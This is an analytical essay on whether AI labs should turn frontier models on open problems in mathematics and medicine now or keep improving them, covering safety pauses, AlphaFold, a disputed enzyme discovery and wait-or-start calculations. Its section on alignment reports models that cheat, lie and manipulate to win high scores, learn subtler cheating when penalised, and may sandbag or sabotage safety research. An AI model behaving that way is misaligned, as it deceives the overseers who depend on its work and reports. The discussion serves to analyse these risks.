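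The same episode weakens the strict version of the safety argument. OpenAI found the faults because staff were using the model on real work while monitoring it. According to The Indian Express, in *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, the company then wrote new tests based on what staff had seen, trained the model further and gave people better ways to watch and interrupt long sessions before restoring access. If OpenAI had banned all internal use until the model was proven safe, it might not have learned what needed fixing. Testing has to include some long, difficult jobs, and open problems are a natural choice.

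The plausibility of this defence depends on the size of the run. The Czech site Root.cz, in *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*, describes OpenAI's October manuscripts as a by-product of testing the unreleased model. That is plausible, because a run across thousands of problems shows where a model succeeds and fails. It is much less plausible for OpenAI's attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. In September the company ran 10,000 agents on it, at a cost of millions of dollars, after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on it too. Understanding AI, in *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, attributes the effort to a desire for prestige. Hiner reported in the newsletter The Deep View that OpenAI described the model it used as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

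None of this proves that OpenAI was withholding that particular model on safety grounds, since labs also hold models back for other reasons. In 2025, OpenAI did not immediately release the model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Jerry Tworek, then at OpenAI, explained that public releases need a high level of "polish" (The Decoder, *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*).

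Anthropic also has an internal model, which its August risk report calls "Model 2". It is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only employees will use it. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may be keeping Model 2 in-house because it specialised the model for internal tasks, thinks it too dangerous to release, or worries that releasing it would help competitors move faster. Whatever the reason, a lab that trusts a withheld model with its own research cannot easily argue that using it for number theory is too risky.

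Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If that happens, caution will widen the gap between what labs have and what outsiders can use. Outside specialists could still do a lot with older models, but only the labs could try the strongest ones on open problems, so putting safety first would make it more important for labs to do so.

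### Alignment as an open problem

Alignment is part of AI development, unlike open problems in mathematics or biology, but it is also a problem that specialists have stated and nobody has solved. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI described value alignment, the question of what an AI fundamentally cares about, as the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence (*Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety* collects its statements). Christiano thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

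A lab that wants to use its models on unsolved problems could therefore start with alignment. Hassabis looks for problems whose solutions help solve many others, and alignment fits that description unusually well. A lab that could show a model was trustworthy could release it sooner and run it for longer, with fewer people watching, on problems in every field. Under Anthropic's exemption for safety work, a new Claude can start on alignment research the day its training ends, two weeks before anyone may use it to make the next Claude more capable.

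Checking the results would be harder than in mathematics, because no software can confirm that a model has good values. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When researchers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose a lab asks such a model for a training method that reduces deception, and scores the method by how rarely a test catches a deceptive answer. The model could do well with a method that reduces deception or with one that helps deceptive answers get past the test, and the lab couldn't tell which it had received from the score alone.

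A model might also do the work badly. Anthropic's risk report judges that current models probably couldn't hide it well if they deliberately held back on safety research or sabotaged it. Mowshowitz agrees that the company would probably catch deliberate holding back over time. He is less sure about a model that does mediocre work because it lacks motivation, which he says already happens to some extent. Human researchers can repeat suspicious experiments, but repeating enough of them to notice a pattern would use up some of the expert time that automation was supposed to save.

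So a lab has good reason to use models for alignment research, but less reason to rely on their conclusions. The work seems safest when people can check the results without relying on the model, for example when the model finds a reproducible fault in another model.

### Do safety and problem-solving compete?

The safety argument is strongest when a project on an open problem takes resources away from safety work, but often it takes very little. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) needed to find Astra's ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its price for Sol. That is too little computing to hold back a safety team. Researchers also spent time preparing the papers and formal proofs, but the mathematicians who do that may not be the people a lab needs to secure its network.

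This argument has limits, because a company can move people between quite different jobs when it decides the matter is urgent, as Anthropic did when it transferred 150 engineers. Very large runs on open problems also use the same monitoring systems and reviewers that safety work depends on. Ten thousand agents working on a theorem can produce far more activity than a small team can follow, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether the run is acceptable. A lab can put safety first and still run a small mathematics project, but probably not a huge one started in a hurry.

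AI labs have an obvious commercial motive to release their models. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that AI companies should be "selling solutions" in areas such as cybersecurity rather than "selling fear", and she also saw opportunities in life sciences and drug development. OpenAI had not yet made a profit, according to The Irish Times' *AI firms should ‘sell solutions’ rather than ‘fear’* (2026). An unprofitable company will like any argument for getting more people to use its product. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since Ryu got his proof whatever the company's motive, but it explains why labs might prefer a general release even when access for selected researchers would serve science nearly as well.

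Caution can also be good for business. In *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Outlook India raises the tension between Amodei's call for a slowdown and Anthropic's preparations at the time to sell shares. After he announced the training delay on November 30, the shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, though one morning's price is weak evidence about motives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that regulating frontier labs would let companies with many lawyers write the rules and shut others out. Amodei answers such doubts by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

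It is unclear whether labs will keep their promises when doing so requires large sacrifices. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable, and weakened its pledge to pause. Mowshowitz now expects that if a model technically crossed a lab's danger threshold but seemed harmless, the lab would change the threshold or find some other way around it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but gives no reason to think the company would recognise when that happens.

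Promises about outside scrutiny have also shrunk. In September Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of what Altman promised. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October, saying that the companies were not being nearly careful enough (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

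In 2026, at least, the labs sometimes did more than their written pledges required. No law forced Anthropic to delay its next model or OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but for now the company decides what counts as satisfactory.

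## The case for applying models to open problems now

Applying models to open problems now could help people who can't wait for better models. Someone who dies in 2027 gains nothing from a cure that arrives in 2028, even if a better model found it more cheaply. Today's models also have useful abilities that nobody has used yet, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on further AI research. While a lab keeps its strongest model to itself, only the lab can apply it to open problems.

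To illustrate the harm from delay, suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year. A cure that comes a month earlier would save about 8,300 people, and one that comes a day earlier would save about 274. A lab that puts 10,000 chips on the disease for a month would spend $11 million to $22 million at rental prices. If the work is certain to bring the cure forward by a day, it costs about $40,000 to $80,000 per life saved. If it has a one in a hundred chance of doing so, the expected cost per life saved is about $4 million to $8 million.

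So almost everything depends on a probability that nobody knows. The answer also depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. If they would have produced a better model a day sooner, and that model would have been used to cure several such diseases, patients would have been better off if the chips had gone to the model.

Delay does far more harm in medicine than in mathematics. Some theorems turn out to be useful, but nobody dies because a conjecture stays open for another year. Yet models have produced their most impressive results in mathematics.

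After reading through the mathematics that OpenAI's unreleased model produced, the economist Kevin Bryan thought in October 2026 that it belonged on front pages around the world. But he wrote that if he were running strategy at a lab, his first priority would be to "do this for medicine, oncology, battery efficiency, etc as fast as possible". Mowshowitz quotes the post in his newsletter, thezvi.

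Bryan's post is a passing remark, and he doesn't explain how a lab would "do this" for oncology. OpenAI's model averaged about three hours of computing per solution, and software could check many of the proofs, but no program can check whether a molecule shrinks a tumour. Batteries are somewhat easier to test because they don't require patients, but a chemist still has to charge and discharge one many times to learn how long it lasts.

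Outsiders can also sometimes do the work without a lab's internal model. In the same newsletter, a user named Sauers claims that agents running on released models had already solved some of the October problems, and wonders what percentage required the internal model. Outsiders could have done much of the work if that percentage is small. Even if it is large, the lab can let an oncologist, for example, use the model under supervision rather than take up oncology itself.

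### OpenAI's science programme and Altman's choice

OpenAI created a division called OpenAI for Science in 2025. By early 2026 its main product was Prism, a free program for writing scientific papers with GPT-5.2 built in, and the division had signed partnerships with the US Department of Energy and Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to R&D World.

The programme's stated aim is to help scientists do their own research. Describing their work with GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that scientists set the agenda by defining the questions, choosing the methods and validating the results. The company also wanted its general models to use specialised scientific tools where they exist. In OpenAI's January 2026 report on AI as a scientific collaborator, Kevin Weil, who runs the division, said that more researchers were using its models on open problems and that science was entering "a new acceleration phase".

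The Decoder took the title of *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* from Weil's forecast for the year. OpenAI executives had earlier claimed falsely that GPT-5 had solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, and had to delete their posts. Weil had since become more careful about what the models could do, and described GPT-5 as more of a sparring partner than an oracle.

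All of this is indirect application. By October 2026 OpenAI was also running a model on thousands of open problems itself, and Altman responded to the results by writing "We are entering a new era of discovery now", as ETV Bharat reported. He didn't say in the post who should do the discovering. In the October run, OpenAI put the questions to the model, and most mathematicians learned of the work when the company published the answers.

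Altman had discussed the choice between uses of compute a year earlier, in his essay *Abundant Intelligence*. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor, but that people would have to pick one if compute was short. He concluded that "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build", and proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

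At a gigawatt a week, a second 10 gigawatts would take ten weeks to build, so students would not wait long for AI tutors. But Altman expected it to take years to reach that rate, and until then someone has to choose which uses get priority. His essay argues for buying more chips but doesn't explain how OpenAI should divide the ones it has.

The 10-gigawatt figure came with a "maybe" and no calculation. The blog post *Sam Altman* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) asked whether Altman was a visionary, a hype machine or both. *Sam Altman says AI could one day cure cancer* (Panchutantra, 2025) reported that cancer specialists were cautious.

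Altman has also given a reason to put AI research first. In *The Gentle Singularity*, another 2025 essay, he called scientific progress the biggest driver of progress overall, but he thought the most significant thing about advanced AI was perhaps its use to speed up AI research. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would be quite different. He was making the same argument as Good, a year before he announced the era of discovery.

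### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He expected it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He admitted that he had no rigorous method for making this list and that it would almost certainly be wrong in the details.

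His argument starts with an estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools that let scientists measure or change living things precisely, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general.

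Amodei therefore thinks that someone able to connect what biologists already know could make hundreds of such discoveries, and that many don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. If he is right, biology has its own overhang of data and published papers that nobody has put together.

But the 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. By this he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work alone for weeks, direct laboratory experiments and run as millions of copies. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. The essay is therefore at least as good an argument for building the better model first as for using the models of its day. It also strengthens the case for starting now, because if a century of medical progress is at stake, each year of delay does great harm.

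The essay also explains why Anthropic had not talked more about these benefits. Amodei thought market forces would bring most of them about anyway, while people could still change how large the risks turned out to be. On that view, a lab's own work on disease adds less than it seems to, because another company would eventually do it. Someone worried about delay can answer that the wait itself does harm, and that basic biology has few paying customers to speed it up.

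In September 2026 Amodei, who had just called for a slower pace of AI development, told the UN Security Council that he expected "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases. These positions are consistent if a lab makes that progress with the models it already has. They are harder to reconcile with his 2024 essay, in which he expected the major gains to come from a much stronger model.

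### AlphaFold and the wait for a drug

Google DeepMind worked on problems outside AI before it had a general model. Its best-known result concerns proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and biologists used to work out each shape in the laboratory, sometimes over years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shape from the order of the amino acids alone. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind solved this half-century-old problem in 2021, about five years after Hassabis's team started on it. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*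 (2026).

DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaFold only to predict protein structures and trained it on structures that other scientists had already measured. It can't write a program or prove a theorem, and making it more accurate wouldn't help with number theory. Amodei called it a narrow tool in a narrow domain. It did follow Sutton's advice in one respect, since it learned from data and outperformed decades of careful physics modelling.

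AlphaFold is the best historical example in favor of starting early. A lab that had put all its resources into a general model in 2016 would probably have had nothing to offer protein researchers in 2021. Even now, a general model may not be the best tool for studying proteins. Pachocki expects his point about weather models to hold for protein folding too, according to The Transcript Desk's transcript.

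However, AlphaFold's success doesn't show how likely a lab is to succeed by working through a long list of open problems with its existing models. DeepMind picked a problem that suited AI unusually well and had to build a new system to solve it. OpenAI and Anthropic would now mostly give an open problem to a model they already have, which takes much less work but may also achieve less.

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn the work into medicines. Its drug design engine, IsoDDE, estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target as well as where it fits, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make and test. In February 2026 the company claimed that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins. Nobody has independently replicated such results, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*.

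Investors are backing the use of AI models in drug discovery. On November 17, 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised another $5 billion, for a total of about $7.7 billion. It reported positive preclinical results, meaning results from tests done before any on people, in oncology and immunology. But none of its drug candidates had yet entered clinical trials (pharmaphorum, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round*, 2026).

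Hassabis once expected trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. The Pharma Letter reports that several candidates were in the last studies required before a company asks permission to test a drug on people. The November announcement, made with about six weeks of the year left, included the phrase "setting the stage for clinical entry" but no date.

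DeepMind solved the protein problem, one of the great problems in biology, but Isomorphic, the company it created to make medicines from the solution, has not yet given one to a patient. Solving the problem a month earlier might not have helped patients any sooner. This isn't evidence that Isomorphic has failed, because five years is a short time in drug development and outsiders don't know why the date slipped.

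### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic has tried the same thing with a general model. It formed a biology research group in spring 2026 and built a laboratory for it in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic published the group's first finding that September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

The scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to find interesting new ones in databases with billions of gene sequences from seawater, soil and other habitats. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that Anthropic said would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

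One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats, much like those in CRISPR, in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART and had human scientists run the first experiments, which suggest it may be programmable, as CRISPR is.

Nobody knows yet what ART does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released. Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota geneticist not involved in the work, found the results very interesting but said they neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain the mechanism, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the repeats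 and the extra protein as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. He told the New York Times that he came across the enzymes in 2022, and that he and his colleagues recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not yet published the work. They nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons" because they occur in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. They had also been using Claude for three years. Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons with it, along with an unpublished analysis of the experimental data that Anthropic's agents later used. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific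 discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article.

Mestre fears that Anthropic trained later models on what he had told Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. The newspaper's reporters saw messages and files that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research, but these can't establish whether his findings reached the agents. Mestre acknowledges that "coincidences happen" and says nobody can be sure without a closer look at what the agents did. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

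Mestre's claim that he knew about the enzymes earlier is stronger than his suspicion about the training data. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that he had been talking with Mestre about these systems for years and that many people in the field knew of them. A 2023 patent filing that lists Mestre as a co-inventor also covers the enzymes.

Even if the agents worked entirely on their own, the episode only modestly supports applying models directly to open problems. It shows that a general model can do this kind of search in under a day. But people had already found the system, and the search wasn't what delayed them. After four years Mestre's group had still not published, and Anthropic must now do the same slow lab work to find out what ART is for. The clearest gain is that other biologists can now read about the system in a preprint. If a lab had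 asked a few specialists before starting, it might have chosen something nobody had found.

### Are experiments the real limit?

The main objection to Bryan's plan is that medicine is held back by slow testing, not by a shortage of reasoning. Suppose a drug takes ten years, with two spent deciding what to make and eight spent testing it. A model that could do all the deciding in an afternoon would still leave eight years of testing. More chips and better models wouldn't shorten that, because the time is spent growing cells, watching animals and following patients.

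Amodei accepts much of this. He proposes talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and lists other things that can limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and the law requires trials. Good data are scarce because an effect in a living thing is hard to separate from thousands of others. Some experiments must also wait for the results of earlier ones, which is why he doubts that even powerful AI could do a century of biology in a year.

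Pachocki's reply is that people should build around what the technology can do. If a model can suddenly design a huge number of interesting chemical or biological experiments, he said, "it makes sense to build labs that enable that". He expects laboratories to adapt very quickly, with people working alongside the AI, even in fields that might seem likely to resist change because they involve a lot of manual work.

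Extra laboratory capacity shortens a project only when tests can run at the same time. Suppose a project has to test 1,000 molecules and each test takes a month. A laboratory that can run 100 tests at a time needs ten months, while one that can run all 1,000 at once needs one month, so Pachocki is right about this project. But if a project needs ten rounds of month-long tests, and each round depends on the last, it takes ten months in a laboratory of any size. A better model could choose tests well enough that four rounds are enough, but each round would still take a month.

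Protein design offers some evidence for the reply. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two of the company's general models designed new proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs worked, though the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Adaptyv Bio, whose laboratory tested the designs, says a general model should plan such work, specialised models should do tasks such as predicting structures, and an automated laboratory should measure the results and send them back. This is close to what Pachocki has in mind, and it gives narrow systems like AlphaFold a lasting role alongside general ones. However, both companies have a commercial interest in this approach, and a protein that attaches to its target still needs much more development before it could become a medicine.

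Some of the time attributed to experiments is spent on analysis, annotation and coordination, which can stretch a project over years. Anthropic's partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which Fortune described in February 2026, are aimed at this work. Agents can speed it up without a new laboratory, and every project that uses the annotated data benefits.

Trials are harder to shorten. Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large study to tell whether it helps. A drug with a big effect would need fewer patients and could win approval sooner. He points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and, he thinks, could have approved in about two. But vaccine makers could count infections within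 weeks, and the pandemic had governments in a hurry. For a disease that develops over ten years, researchers must wait to see who gets worse, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts it.

Pachocki's reply is therefore convincing for the early stages of research, where a bigger laboratory can test more ideas at once, but much less so for trials. That makes it less likely that a lab could quickly repeat in oncology what OpenAI did in mathematics, as Bryan hopes.

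Slow experiments are a reason to start early, as long as today's models can find candidates worth testing. If testing takes eight years regardless of the model, a drug candidate that enters testing in 2026 finishes in 2034, while one that waits until 2028 for a better model finishes in 2036. Slow experiments are also a reason to spend on laboratories and trials as well as chips. OpenAI could work on 4,000 mathematical problems without laboratories or trials, but Isomorphic plans to put part of its new $5 billion into infrastructure for clinical development, and it has Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson as partners.

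## When waiting for a better model beats starting now

A lab with a fixed number of chips can sometimes solve a hard problem sooner by waiting for a better model before it starts. Whether waiting is faster depends on how long the work would take with today's model and how quickly models improve.

In a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when an astronomer with a long calculation should buy a computer. They take Moore's law to mean that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. An astronomer whose calculation would take 40 months on today's machine could therefore wait 25 months, buy a faster machine, and still finish at about the same time.

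Let W be the number of years the job takes at today's speed, and let g be the continuous yearly rate at which speed grows. A lab that waits t years before starting will finish after

t + W × e^(−gt) years.

The first term is the wait and the second is the work. Waiting one more day is worthwhile if it shortens the work by more than a day, which is true while the job would still take more than 1/g years. So waiting saves time only if W is greater than 1/g. The best wait is ln(gW)/g years, after which the job takes 1/g years.

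Under Moore's law, computing speed grows at a rate g for which 1/g is 26 months. An astronomer whose calculation would take 41 months on today's computers should wait a year before buying one. The calculation would then take 26 months and finish about three months sooner than if it had started at once. Anyone whose calculation would take less than 26 months today should start immediately.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. A crew that leaves early may arrive to find that people in a faster ship have already settled the place. If every crew expects this, nobody leaves, which Kennedy calls an incentive trap. But he found that there is a departure date that gives the earliest arrival. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result: with growth of 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about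 635 years, when the journey would take 145. (The formula above gives a journey of only 72 years at that rate. The two would nearly agree if the 1.4% referred to energy, because a ship's speed rises with the square root of its energy.)

### Falling prices in place of rising speed

Nobody publishes a figure for how quickly models get faster at open problems. The closest substitute is how quickly the price of reaching a fixed test score falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT FutureTech group, found that this price had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI that range from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year.

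Price can serve as a proxy for speed if the lab has a fixed number of chips and can divide the job among them, because a job that needs a tenth of the computing then takes a tenth of the time.

The price falls partly because sellers compete and hardware gets cheaper, neither of which helps a lab that keeps running the chips it has. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone lower the price by a factor of about 3 a year. The table applies the formula to that rate and to three faster ones.

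| Yearly gain | 1/g, the shortest job worth delaying | Best wait for a two-year job | Time until that job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10.9 months | 8.6 months | 19.5 months |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 8.7 months | 16.2 months |
| 10 times | 5.2 months | 8.0 months | 13.2 months |
| 50 times | 3.1 months | 6.3 months | 9.4 months |

If each year's progress cuts the time a job takes to a tenth, a lab that waits eight months before starting a two-year job finishes in 1.1 years, including the wait. But a lab should start a job like OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes problem at once, because waiting a day would shorten the run by only about 33 minutes. Most of the problems that OpenAI's models solved in 2026 took far less computing than that run.

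A lab might also wait to save money. If a project costs $15 million today and prices fall tenfold in a year, the first month of waiting saves $2.6 million, so the lab should wait if having the answer a month earlier is worth less than that. For a $2,000 job, a month's wait saves about $350, which would barely cover the staff time spent deciding whether to wait.

In other cases today's model can't solve the problem at any price, and the lab has to wait for a more capable one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If a problem needs a model that can handle tasks eight times as long, the lab might expect one in about 13 months, after three doublings. The new model may be expensive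 to run at first. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are bigger and reason for longer.

### Changing models halfway

Kennedy's crew can't change engines on the way to Barnard's Star, and the astronomer in Arizona buys only one computer, but a lab can load a new model onto the chips it already uses. If unfinished work carries over and the model steadily improves tenfold each year, a job that would take today's model two years finishes in nine months if the lab starts now, compared with 13 months if it waits.

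How much of an old model's work a new model can use depends on the problem. The new model can continue a search through thousands of cases or extend an unfinished formal proof. But if the problem needs one idea that the old model never produced, months of earlier work may yield only a list of failed approaches.

When work does carry over, the reason to wait is to free the chips for other uses. They do more than four times as much of that job in the ninth month as in the first, so a lab with something better to do with them in the early months should do that and accept a later answer.

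Models also improve in steps. Suppose a lab expects a model three times as efficient in two months and can't switch models partway through a job. It should wait only if the job would take more than three months with the current model.

### Investing in the model or applying it

A lab that wants to solve many problems also has to decide how long to keep improving its model, because the chips that improve it can't solve problems at the same time. Suppose the lab wants as many results as possible by a fixed date, T years from now, and values each result equally whenever it arrives. It can use its chips to improve the model, whose capability then grows at rate g, or to solve problems, which produces results at a rate proportional to the capability the model has reached.

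If the lab invests everything for s years and then applies the model for the rest of the time, its total output is e^(gs) × (T − s). Another day of investment raises the output of every remaining day by a small fraction but uses up one of those days. The two effects balance when 1/g years remain. If investment makes the model 10 times as productive each year, the lab should spend all its effort on improving the model until about five months before the deadline, then spend the remaining time applying it.

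With three years to go, this plan produces as much work as today's model would in 160 years. Splitting the effort evenly throughout produces the equivalent of 13 years, and applying today's model from the start produces three. If the deadline is less than five months away, the lab should start applying the model immediately.

Waiting looks so good in the model partly because a cure in year three counts as much as a cure in year one. Progress in the model is also proportional to effort, so halving the research compute halves the rate of improvement.

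### What one percent costs

A lab deciding what to do with 1% of its research compute needs to know how much progress that 1% adds, not how valuable its research is as a whole, because the research done with the other 99% continues either way.

Tadepalli's model of AI research allows for parallel efforts that duplicate each other, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If progress varied with the square root of compute, for example, taking away 1% of the compute would slow progress by about 0.5%, a loss of a little under two days of progress a year. Taking away each of the next few percent would lose about the same amount, but the loss would grow as the research budget shrank. Taking away the last 1% of the original compute would lose more than 36 days.

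Spending figures give another rough estimate of how much a cut in compute would slow progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that when a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending shows how strongly output responds to it. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If compute made up the other two thirds, and progress rose in proportion to total research effort, a 1% cut in compute would lose a lab about 2.4 days of progress a year. This assumes that managers judged their needs correctly.

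Under the square-root assumption, OpenAI could have used the 1% to complete four to seven projects in 2025, but it would have given up two days of its later model's output. If the later model would solve 1,000 comparable problems a year, it would solve about five in two days, and the lab would roughly break even. If it would solve 10,000 a year, the lab should keep the 1% in research on its own models, unless the early answers are worth much more than the late ones.

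With diminishing returns, a lab loses little by diverting a small share of its resources from improving its AI to research problems, but doing so isn't always worthwhile. In the fixed-deadline model with square-root returns, the lab does best by shifting to research problems gradually, starting about eight months before the deadline, instead of switching all at once about five months before it. Until then, it still does best by putting everything into improving its AI, as long as it loses nothing by getting its answers late.

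### Does AI progress speed itself up?

These calculations treat g as constant, but it may rise if AI systems do more of the research behind their successors. Suppose the pace doubles, so that models improve by a factor of 100 a year instead of 10. The shortest job worth delaying then falls from 5.2 months to 2.6. A lab with a two-year job should wait about six months and can expect to finish in eight and a half months, including the wait.

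Anthropic's own measurements show that Claude is doing much more of the company's research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index that rates research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

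At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, the tasks left to people limit how much faster the research can go. Once Claude was writing most of the company's code, people couldn't review it fast enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In November, after an investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times that rate (findings summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's researchers estimated that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The economics blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes METR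 as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

This is the best evidence so far that progress at a frontier lab has sped up, but outsiders can't verify it. METR used Anthropic's private capability index, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further progress. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

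Even a doubling doesn't show that progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. They estimate that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points. A one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to produce another point.

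The economists estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The economists think the engineers probably overestimated, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

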